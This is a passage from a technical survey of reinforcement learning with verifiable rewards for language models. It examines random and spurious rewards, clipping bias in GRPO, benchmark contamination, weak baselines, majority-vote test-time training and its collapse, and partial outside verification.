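| Sober | 61.6% | 93.1% | 9.2 points | 16.9 points |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% | 7.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 2.0 points | 9.7 points |

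*The last two columns are calculated. They assume that the trained models would still score 70.8% and 78.5%, their results with the default prompt.*

Better formatting doesn't explain the effect, since the prompt with the most readable answers wasn't the most accurate. Shao and colleagues say that other randomly picked irrelevant prompts did not always help, so the 19.4-point gain came from a successful pick and isn't what an arbitrary text would add. In a separate post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they leave open whether the sensitivity is "a feature or a bug".

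Mao and colleagues applied a similar control to the training prompts, replacing each question with random tokens and rewarding responses by coin toss. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. Some runs thus improved without solvable questions or informative rewards, but only if the prompt indicated the kind of task.

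### The weak-baseline objection

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many reported gains come partly from measuring the untrained model poorly. They reviewed seven widely read papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared the accuracy each reported for its untrained model with Qwen's official figures or with standardized evaluations. Most reported much lower baselines, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the properly measured untrained one. Better prompts, the recommended sampling temperature, a longer output limit, a more tolerant answer parser or a few worked examples would raise the baseline without changing any weights.

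Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, subtracts about 15 points from every gain in an early draft to account for the objection. This leaves gains of about 15 points for correct rewards, 10 for wrong labels, 5 for random rewards and none for the format reward.

The subtraction assumes that a better evaluation would help only the untrained model. If it added 15 points to the trained models as well, the gains would stay the same. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not test the trained models, so their comparison can't show whether the assumption holds.

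Experiments by Shao and colleagues in Spurious Rewards provide some support for the objection. The team repeated training with each prompt and found that the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts led to similar final accuracy, although their untrained scores differed by up to 13.8 points. Training thus made up for a poor prompt, so runs that start from one show a larger gain. The team acknowledges that papers using different prompts report different baselines, but maintains that its results hold across prompts.

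The correct-reward run beat the coin-toss run by 7.7 points, a difference that doesn't depend on the baseline. The objection does affect the share of the gain that the coin-toss run reproduces, which is 74% with the default prompt but would be about 50% with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt if the final scores stayed the same. A weak baseline adds the same number of points to both gains, so it makes an uninformative reward look closer in value to a correct one.

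### A sound set of controls

In the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families and including uninformative rewards as diagnostic controls. A study that claims a gain from verifiable rewards needs the following comparisons.

| Control | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, tested with several prompts and a few worked examples | The gain available without training |
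| Coin-toss reward | The gain from the algorithm and the model when J is 0 |
| Format-only reward | The gain from learning to state an answer |
| Reward for a suspected habit, and a correct reward that forbids it | The gain from that habit |
| Inverted reward, which is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for correct ones | Whether training responds to the direction of the signal |
| Another model family and a different task | Whether the gain depends on what pretraining supplied |

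The inverted reward comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which used it alongside random rewards and wrong labels on MATH-500 and on newly generated arithmetic. According to *Mirage or Method?*, the results of such experiments depend on how well the untrained model already fits the task, as measured by pass@k. If the untrained model is weak at the task, an uninformative reward has less existing ability to bring out.

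The control has to use the same algorithm as the main run. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses and doesn't clip, and with REBEL, which fits the update by regression. Accuracy changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. So even if accuracy stays flat in an RLOO control, random rewards could still explain a gain under GRPO, and a GRPO control with only one seed could show either a gain or a loss.

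Random rewards carry no information about correctness, but an experimenter can reintroduce some by choosing the best checkpoint or seed by test accuracy. Mao and colleagues prove that with independent coin-toss rewards, replacing the verifier with any other leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged, provided that no training decision depends on the verifier. That selection breaks this condition. The fair figure for a control is the average test accuracy over all seeds at a step fixed in advance. At Mao and colleagues' most responsive checkpoint, that average was 40.3%, while the best run reached 77.5%.

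## Why uninformative rewards can raise scores: clipping, memorized benchmarks and model strength

Researchers disagree about why coin-toss rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Some attribute the gain to clipping in GRPO's objective, which may favor responses the model was already likely to give. Others argue that the benchmark questions were in the model's pretraining data, or that noisy rewards do little harm to a strong enough model.

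### A random reward has no average direction

Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes code in about two thirds of its responses, so a coin toss both rewards and penalizes more responses with code than without. If 10 of 16 responses contain code and half of each kind win the toss, five code responses get an advantage of +1 and five get −1. For this reason, Shao and colleagues say in the slides for their paper that it is intuitive but inaccurate to explain the reinforcement of code by the larger number of code responses that random rewards favor.

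The pushes cancel on average for any group size and any chance of reward. The tosses treat all the responses in a group alike, so every response has the same expected advantage. GRPO's advantages add up to zero in every group, so this shared value must be zero:

E[Aᵢ | responses] = 0

When the reward is random, each response's contribution to the first gradient step after sampling is its advantage times a factor that depends only on the response. Each contribution therefore averages zero, even after GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the response length. Oertell and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the training objective. Every model earns the same expected reward, so changing the model can't raise it, and accuracy averaged over seeds should stay flat.

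Random rewards still change the model at every step. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates an average absolute advantage of 0.967 for groups of 16, so coin tosses push individual responses about as hard as correct rewards do when half the group is correct. A single run's score can drift up or down by chance, but an average gain over many runs requires a bias somewhere in the algorithm or the model.

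### How the cap can create a direction

GRPO's cap has no effect until a token's probability ratio ρ leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so the cap can introduce bias only after the first gradient step on a batch. The small-step theory behind the bandit model does not include this effect.

Hold a token's ratio fixed and average over the coin tosses. Let μ be the average size of the positive part of the advantage, about 0.48 in groups of 16. The expected slope of the objective with respect to ρ is then

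- +μ if ρ is below 0.8;
- 0 if ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2;
- −μ if ρ is above 1.2.

When the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is above 1.2, the cap removes the gradient from positive advantages but keeps the gradient from negative ones. Below 0.8, it does the reverse. The cap therefore pulls tokens back toward their old probabilities. Shao and colleagues define the clipping bias as the difference between the expected gradients with and without the cap.

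For tokens with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, this pull acts only upward. A token at 0.85, for example, can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, but it would need an impossible probability of 1.02 to reach its upper limit. A token at 0.5 can leave its range of 0.4 to 0.6 on either side, so it has no such built-in advantage.

A second version of the argument, which Chen and colleagues describe before disputing it, compares absolute changes in probability. Before clipping stops the push, a token at 0.70 can rise to 0.84, while a token at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. This alone doesn't favor likely tokens, because the token at 0.70 can also fall to 0.56, while the one at 0.05 can fall only to 0.04. The symmetry breaks only when the ceiling at a probability of 1 limits how far a token can rise.

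The derivation also treats the ratio and the advantage as independent, although each response keeps the same advantage for the whole batch. A token's ratio often exceeds 1.2 because its own response was randomly rewarded, and then the slope is zero instead of −μ. The pull back toward the old probability appears when updates on other responses have moved the token, so it may be weaker in practice than the averages suggest.

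Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) separate the effects of the two limits in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.95 and all the others share 0.05. If the likely token falls to 0.93, the others gain 40% and pass the upper limit. If it rises to 0.97, they lose 40% and pass the lower one. Both limits therefore mainly affect unlikely tokens. The upper limit stops these tokens from gaining more probability but still lets them lose it, which lowers the entropy of the model's output. The lower limit stops them from losing more probability but lets them recover, which raises entropy.

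Their proof assumes that one token dominates at each position and that every context has its own adjustable scores. The first assumption is realistic. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. To check the second, they copied a Qwen2.5-3B model and its optimizer state after one update, then applied the next update with neither limit, with each limit alone, and with both. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006, so equal limits lowered it overall.

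Random rewards also lowered entropy in training runs with Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. When training started from random weights, so that all tokens were about equally likely, entropy stayed roughly constant, so the bias depends on the uneven probabilities that pretraining produces.

### When sharpening helps

Reducing entropy raises accuracy only if the responses that gain probability are correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 50% of the time and two wrong answers 30% and 20% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, a simple form of sharpening, raises the right answer to 66%. If the right answer starts at 30% and a wrong one at 50%, the same operation lowers the right answer to 24%.

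This would explain why random rewards lowered entropy in all three model families but raised scores mainly in Qwen models. Writing code, the most common habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is associated with correct answers in that model but with wrong ones in OLMo2-7B-SFT. Clipping would push models toward their existing habits, and pretraining would determine whether that helps.

If the gain comes purely from sharpening, it should appear when researchers sample responses and disappear under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so making likely tokens even likelier doesn't change the answers. A gain that remains under greedy decoding requires a change in which token ranks first. If sharpening is the only cause, lowering the untrained model's sampling temperature should also produce a similar gain, as it did for the Qwen model in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment,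 and pass@k should stay level or fall for large k.

### Training without the cap

If clipping causes the gains, they should disappear without it. Shao and colleagues removed or avoided clipping in several ways and found that scores varied more between runs and improved little or not at all on average.

Oertell and colleagues tested the bias outside language models, on a bandit problem with two equally rewarding arms. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient without a cap, did not favor either arm. GRPO drifted toward whichever arm it was more likely to choose at the start. The problem involves no benchmark that a model could have memorized. GRPO's normalization keeps the expected advantage at zero, so the cap is the most likely source of the drift, although the experiment compared whole algorithms and did not test the effect of removing only the cap.

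Chen and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used Shao and colleagues' main settings and ran several trials with and without the cap. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without the cap and sometimes declined with it. The cap affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%.

Four tokens could still matter if they fall where a response commits to either code or prose. The cap mainly affects unlikely tokens, which are common at such points. The low rate makes a large effect less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

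Chen and colleagues also calculate that, with their training settings, the uncapped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction the cap adds. They conclude that the cap supplies no meaningful learning signal. But this bound covers only size, and direction also matters. Under random rewards the uncapped part averages zero, while the correction may keep the same sign. If it did, a correction one seventeenth as large would match the accumulated scatter of the uncapped part after about 290 independent responses (17²), and a batch of 128 questions with 16 responses each contains 2,048. The calculation also uses the optimizer's learning rate for weights as the step size for token scores, which is a different quantity.

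Their entropy measurements are harder to reconcile with sharpening as the only cause. Entropy fell with the cap and rose without it, but accuracy improved in runs of both kinds. Chen and colleagues explain the rise with a second-order effect. When there are two options, a coin-toss reward is equally likely to raise or lower the difference in their scores by the same amount. If the likelier option has a probability of 90%, changing the difference by 1 moves that probability to 96% or 77%. On average, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.35 and the option's probability falls to 86%. Starting from 50%, the same change moves the probability to 73% or 27%, and entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58. Average entropy rises when the likelier option's probability is above about 82% and falls when it is below that.

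Without the cap, random rewards slightly weaken a model's strongest tendencies on average. If scores rise over many uncapped runs, sharpening can't explain the increase.

Differences in setup may explain some of the conflict. According to Chen and colleagues, their prompt asked the model to put its answer in a box, and Shao and colleagues' prompt did not. Oertell and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, trained on a different set of problems, and used half the batch size and a fifth of the learning rate. Chen and colleagues think the published results are not directly comparable.

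### Benchmark questions in the pretraining data

Random rewards might also help a model recall answers it has already seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave models the first 60% of each benchmark question and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.60% | 3.80% |
| AMC | 42.17% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 0% |
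| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.37% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose questions are newer than the model, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. Llama's near-zero scores show that the missing endings are not easy to guess, so Qwen's pretraining data very probably contained many MATH-500 questions. It is less certain that Qwen also recalls the answers, because it could reconstruct a question and then solve it.

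The pattern matches Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains from uninformative rewards, which were clear on AIME 2024 and small on AIME 2025.

The Fudan team then repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which no model could have seen. The expressions had 5 or 10 steps of calculation, and the team used 700 for training and 300 for validation at each length. The answers are long decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be 1. The team therefore used a reward between 0 and 1 that falls as the absolute and relative error of the answer increase.

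With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards or wrong labels, training was unstable, and any small gains faded as the expressions grew from 5 to 10 steps. With inverted rewards, performance collapsed quickly.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* combines memorization with the clipping argument. A memorized answer consists of tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as the one at 0.85, and clipping pushes their probabilities only upward. In the 10-step expressions, a typical answer token had a probability of about 0.5, where clipping favors neither direction. On this view, clipping makes memorized answers more likely, and contamination explains why those answers are correct.

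The team also argues that the arithmetic results rule out mathematical ability as the explanation for Qwen's gains, because a capable model should benefit from random rewards on new questions too. But ten-step expressions with decimal answers are hard for the untrained model, so this explanation also predicts no gain there. A clean comparison would need new questions that the model solves as often as those in MATH-500.

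Mao and colleagues' results suggest that random rewards can help without contamination, since they also helped one OLMo-2 checkpoint on synthetic word problems. In their slides, Shao and colleagues report that Qwen's code answers hold up when the numbers in a question change but not when the wording does. This pattern fits a model that has learned a method for questions with familiar wording, because a model reciting stored answers would fail when the numbers changed.

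The Fudan team also found that wrapping questions in the official chat template made the Qwen base models much less accurate before training. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training restored the accuracy it had without the template under greedy decoding, which supports the weak-baseline objection.

### Looking for memorized answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined the internal changes using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the checkpoints that Shao and colleagues had trained with uninformative rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is 1 when a model is certain of every token and rises as it becomes less certain. Over 150 steps of training on wrong labels, perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues conclude that Qwen became more certain of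 memorized answers but worse at modeling ordinary text.

To locate the stored answers, Yan and colleagues copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy this recovered. Copying from the feed-forward parts of the layers recovered more than copying from the attention parts. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Other measurements also pointed to layers 18 to 20. Yan and colleagues interpret these layers as the trigger for recalling an answer, and the later layers as adapting to that signal.

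They tested this by restoring the original feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked, barely changed on questions they classed as stable, and stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench.

The definition of a leaked question weakens this evidence. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions that the model learned to format or to solve with code. In the weight-restoring tests, the untrained model already answered 78% of these questions correctly, so many of them weren't reliably wrong before training. Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath as contaminated, and restoring the layers lowered accuracy on its leaked questions from 88% to 72%. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of MinervaMath questions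 in the Fudan team's test, so the layers may support improvements that don't depend on memorized questions.

Yan and colleagues also kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 and restored the rest. This gave 46% on MinervaMath, below the untrained model's 50%, so the gain requires changes in other layers.

In a separate test, they scaled the activity of ten neurons in layer 18 up or down, which changed accuracy on the contaminated sets by +4.4 and −3.8 points. They chose the neurons partly because these neurons promote tokens in the correct answer, so amplifying them may partly supply the answer. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the scaling had no consistent effect on the uncontaminated set.

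In the most selective test, a probe reads the activity in layer 19 and halves the strength of 50 neurons only if the question looks leaked. The probe fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had gone from getting wrong to getting right, and the model then lost 19 of those 128 correct answers. It never fired on 30 questions from AIME 2025 or 100 from LiveMathBench. At least some of the MATH-500 gain therefore seems to depend on a mechanism that newer questions don't activate. The 109 answers that stayed correct could have other causes, or could come from memories that the partial suppression left intact.

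### Does the model have to be strong already?

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training task. They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Without the cap, random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply. The model also improved with the cap. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

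They found the same pattern when training on harder problems from past AIME competitions. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved steadily in the early epochs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated for 20 epochs with little improvement.

Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination can't explain the gains. The small Qwen model's failure suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce them. The Llama model's gain is weaker evidence, because Chen and colleagues describe both its base model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

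To explain the role of strength, they model a group in which n of G responses are correct. With correct rewards, the distances of the n correct responses from the group mean add up to n(G − n)/G. With coin tosses, the same sum averages zero. They call the shortfall damage and show that

average damage = n(G − n)/G

variance of damage = n(G − n)/(4G)

In a group of 16 responses, the average damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Chen and colleagues infer that random rewards damage stronger models less, so these models are more likely to improve. They also show that for models that are right more than half the time, a growing share of the damage comes from correct responses that miss a reward rather than wrong ones that receive one.

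This mathematical model explains why stronger language models lose less, but not why scores rise. At any level of strength, the average damage equals the signal that correct rewards would have provided, so random rewards provide no signal on average. The damage is small for a strong model because it had little left to learn from correct rewards. The formula is symmetric in correct and incorrect responses, so a group with 2 correct responses out of 16 has the same average damage, 1.75, as a group with 14.

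Chen and colleagues use the variance to explain why training curves look smoother for models that start near 70% accuracy than for models that start near 50%. But going from 8 to 11 correct responses out of 16 only reduces the standard deviation of the damage from 1 to 0.93, which seems too little to explain a visible difference.

Strength could also matter because a strong model's favored responses are more often correct, so sharpening is more likely to help it. But this explanation still relies on the cap to cause the sharpening. It doesn't explain the gains without the cap, or the gain in Mao and colleagues' OLMo-2 checkpoint, which solved only 13.5% of the problems before training with random rewards.

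### What would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that fits | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping sharpens existing habits | The gain disappears when the cap cannot act | Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping, and Oertell and colleagues' bandit | Chen and colleagues' gains without clipping |
| The model recalls benchmark questions | The gain appears only on questions in the pretraining data | The completion test, and the small gains on AIME 2025 | Mao and colleagues' gains on synthetic problems |
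| The model is already strong | The gain depends on the starting pass rate, on old and new questions alike | Chen and colleagues' runs with stronger models | Mao and colleagues' gains from a pass rate of 13.5% |

The explanations are compatible, since clipping could amplify a memorized answer in one model and a useful method in another. An experiment should therefore vary each factor separately.

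The cleanest way to disable the cap is to take one gradient step on each batch of responses. Deleting the cap from a run with several steps per batch also removes protection against exploding gradients, so any change in accuracy could come from unstable training instead. The single-step runs would need the same total number of gradient steps as the capped runs.

To test for memorization, researchers could use OLMo-2, whose developers have published its pretraining data. They could search the data for each test question and pair every question they find with a new one that the model solves equally often before reward training. A gain on only the old questions would suggest recall, while equal gains on both would suggest general habits or model strength. Grouping the pairs by the model's pass rate before reward training would show whether the gain depends on how strong the model already was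 on those questions.

As with any random-reward control, each setting would need many seeds and a stopping step fixed in advance. Researchers could measure how much of any remaining gain is sharpening by scoring every run with both greedy decoding and sampling, and scoring the untrained model at several temperatures.

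## Rewards computed from the model's own answers

A trainer can also compute the reward from the model's own responses, for example by rewarding its most common answer. Unlike a coin toss, this reward can carry information about correctness, but that information is already in the model. Comparing the gains from this reward and from correct rewards therefore measures how much of the improvement needs outside information. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training on the answers the model gave most often beforehand produced a gain within two points of that from correct answers, though the model had probably seen the benchmark in pretraining.

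### Majority voting

In that experiment the key for each question stayed fixed, but *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recomputes it at every step. In TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains on the test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and the trainer takes the most common final answer as the key. The trainer then keeps 32 of the responses, gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise, and updates the model with GRPO.

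Label accuracy and reward accuracy both measure how good these rewards are. Label accuracy is the share of questions whose majority answer is right. Reward accuracy is the share of responses that get the same reward as they would from a correct answer key. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, label accuracy started at 37% and reward accuracy at 92%.

The gap arises because a wrong key gives the wrong reward to only two kinds of response, those that match the false answer and those that are correct. Every other response is wrong and gets 0, as it should. If a share w of the responses give the false majority answer and a share g are correct, then

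reward accuracy = 1 − w − g

The untrained model's answers varied so much that, on average, the most common answer to a question made up only 16.6% of them. The model's average pass rate was 12.9%, and these two averages roughly show what happened on a typical question.

| | Majority answer is right | Majority answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 37% | 63% |
| Responses that give the majority answer | 29% | 9% |
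| Responses that are correct | 29% | 3% |
| Reward accuracy | 100% | 87% |
| Signal strength J | 1 | −0.10 |
| Advantage of a response with the majority answer | +1.60 | +3.11 |
| Advantage of a correct response | +1.60 | −0.32 |

*Calculated from the four reported averages, assuming that they describe the same responses. The advantages are for 9 and 3 matching responses out of 32.*

A reward accuracy of 92% is only 5 points better than giving every response a reward of 0. With a pass rate of 13%, rewards of 0 would be right 87% of the time but would teach the model nothing. On the questions with a wrong key, nearly all the accurate rewards are zeros, and only responses that give the false answer get positive advantages.

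Zuo and colleagues attribute the success of training to the accurate zeros, which they call "lucky hits", and to labels that improve as the model does. Another possible reason, based on the table, is that correct majorities are larger than wrong ones. The positive advantages therefore add up to 14.4 in a group with a correct key, compared with 9.3 in a group with a wrong key. This difference doesn't fully make up for the larger number of wrong keys. But a sound method carries over from one question to another, while false answers to different questions usually have little in common, as with the wrong programs that passed MBPP's weak tests.

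### Errors that stay on the hard questions

If random flips corrupted 8% of the rewards, J would be 0.84 on every question. Majority voting also starts with 8% wrong rewards here, but they all fall on the 63% of questions where J is negative, which are mostly hard for the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 questions and 73.33% of AIME 2024 questions.

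The errors also tend to recur. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong answer key. Either the model's most probable answer is wrong, or the most common answer in the sample happens not to be the most probable one. Only the second behaves like random error, which a new sample can correct.

Suppose a model gives a false answer 30% of the time and the correct answer 25% of the time. The correct answer gets more votes than the false one in about a third of groups of 8 responses, but in about a quarter of groups of 64. Sampling more responses averages out random flips, but here it makes the false answer the key more often.

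### Gains on small test sets

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

*Accuracy in percent, before and after training on majority answers.*

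Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with rewards computed from its own answers. It improved on MATH-500 almost as much as when they trained it on the same questions with the correct answers, and it also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. When they split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version on each part, accuracy rose most on the easiest questions, by 45.4 points, and by 16.8 points on the hardest.

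Some of this gain may come from the model learning to finish its responses within the 3,072-token limit. The small model's responses averaged 1,751 to 2,339 tokens before training and 614 to 985 tokens afterwards. A response cut off by the limit usually has no final answer, so a model that stops sooner scores higher even if its reasoning is no better.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) chose 32 training questions, nearly all of which Qwen3-1.7B-Base got wrong by majority vote, and rewarded the model for matching its own majority answer. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and the 2023 AMC had improved. Correct labels can't explain this, so the improvement presumably came from sharpening or better-formed answers.

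### Rewards for confidence

A trainer can also skip the vote and reward responses that the model wrote with confidence. One such reward, self-certainty, comes from a method called RLIF. It measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token are from uniform, and averages this distance over the response:

self-certainty = (1/L) Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ)

Here L is the number of tokens, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and πₜ is the model's distribution at position t. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0 and a 90–10 split scores 0.51. Other versions reward low entropy or a high probability for the whole response. None of these rewards compares answers, so they also work on tasks where voting is impossible.

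He and colleagues compared four confidence rewards with majority voting, and the rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 50-token response is 13 times as probable as a 100-token one. The two entropy rewards led the model to pad its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated more slowly and lasted through one pass over the data.

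### Collapse on large training sets

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 8 responses per problem and no KL penalty. Training on majority-vote answers at first matched or beat training on correct answers on three competition benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, or roughly one pass over the data. The model collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings that He and colleagues found.

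Reward accuracy can fall without any new wrong keys. If 5% of responses to a question are correct and 10% give the false majority answer, reward accuracy is 85%. Once 95% of responses give the false answer and none are correct, it is 5%. Training on the votes drives exactly this concentration. He and colleagues show that if the trainer held the key fixed and optimized fully with a KL penalty of strength β, the majority answer's share would go from p to

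p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a majority answer's share would rise from 30% to 54%. The formula does not contain the pass rate, so the share grows the same way whether the answer is correct or false. They prove that the share approaches 100% if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share. In their tests on four single questions, the share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps.

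This theorem treats each question separately, as the bandit model does. It implies that the trained model can be no more accurate than the untrained model's majority votes, but Zuo and colleagues' models exceeded that limit, in one case by more than 20 points. Training on some questions must therefore have changed the majority answers to others. Experiments by He and colleagues showed this directly. They trained a model, one question at a time, on six questions whose rewards mostly favored wrong responses, and it began to correctly answer two other questions it had previously gotten wrong.

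The same carryover can do harm. He and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions. Runs with up to 128 questions stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. In the largest set, each question came up only about once, so the collapse can't have come from repeatedly rewarding the same false answer to the same question. The model must have learned some habit that makes its responses agree on any question.

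He and colleagues suggest that small sets change the model only locally. GRPO may also protect models trained on small sets. With 32 questions, the model soon gave the same answer to each question nearly every time. When all the responses in a group agree, their advantages are zero, so training largely stops. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the responses disagree.

Changing the settings mostly affected when the model collapsed. It collapsed within 220 steps with 16 responses per problem and within 180 steps with 32, but lasted the whole epoch with 8 or fewer, as expected if more votes make false keys more persistent. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

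The choice of model mattered more. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept its reward accuracy above 0.8. Among seven models, those that collapsed later also improved more on AIME 2024 when trained with correct rewards. For this reason, He and colleagues propose the collapse step as a test of a base model that takes little compute. Larger models collapsed sooner, whereas Zuo and colleagues had found that larger models scored higher on small test sets.

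### Losses behind a flat average

Accuracy can stay the same while the model loses the ability to solve some questions. Suppose it answers each of ten questions correctly 40% of the time. If training makes it always right on four of them and always wrong on the other six, pass@1 is still 40%, but pass@16 falls from nearly 100% to 40%.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this process. Gupta and Joshi report that, pooled over three models, the models lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. For each problem, their proposed remedy, TTRL-Guard, tracks the share of responses that give the leading answer and how often the leading answer has changed in recent steps. These measures don't require true answers, but neither distinguishes a stable correct majority from a stable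 false one.

Other 2026 methods try to use more of the information in the responses. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting keeps only the winning answer, so a 33–31 vote produces the same key as a 60–4 vote. *SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations to give more weight to groups of responses whose activations vary in a structured way, and to responses that resemble the others in their group. On two 8-billion-parameter models, it beat the strongest label-free methods by 2.7 points on mathematics and 1.1 on other reasoning tasks. But the activations come from the same model as the answers, so a mistake that most responses share can still look well supported.

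### A little outside checking

Methods that check only some answers from outside come close to full supervision. Gupta and Joshi describe three:

- JURY-RL submits the majority answer to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Its average over nine benchmarks matched that of training on correct answers for three models. For one of them, the two averages were 35.40 and 35.56.
- Wang, Lu and colleagues, whose work came up earlier, prevented collapse by buying correct answers to 20% of the problems, provided that they chose the problems deliberately. The same number of randomly chosen answers didn't prevent it.
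- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to votes that an outside tool has confirmed. This beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although only 25% to 39% of the responses the tool confirmed were right.

Such an imprecise tool can help because it only has to change which of the leading answers gets the most votes. Suppose 64 responses include 10 correct ones, 14 that share the same false answer, and 40 with various other errors. If the tool confirms 80% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones, only a third of the responses it confirms are right, but its J is 0.5. If each confirmed response counts as three votes, the correct answer gets about 26 votes and the shared false answer about 22. Discarding every unconfirmed response worked worse than weighting the votes, perhaps because too few votes remained.

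A model can check its own answers if checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, and had the model judge its own expressions in a separate step. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judgments, then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The result depended on the wording of the checking prompt. Only one of two prompts worked for the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, while both worked for the instruction-tuned version.

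## What the theory of learning with noisy labels contributes

Long before verifiable-reward training, researchers studied how to train a classifier when some labels are wrong, for example because people labeled images in a hurry. Their results apply to rewards if we treat each response as an example, "correct" or "wrong" as its true label, and the verifier as the labeler.

### Three kinds of label noise

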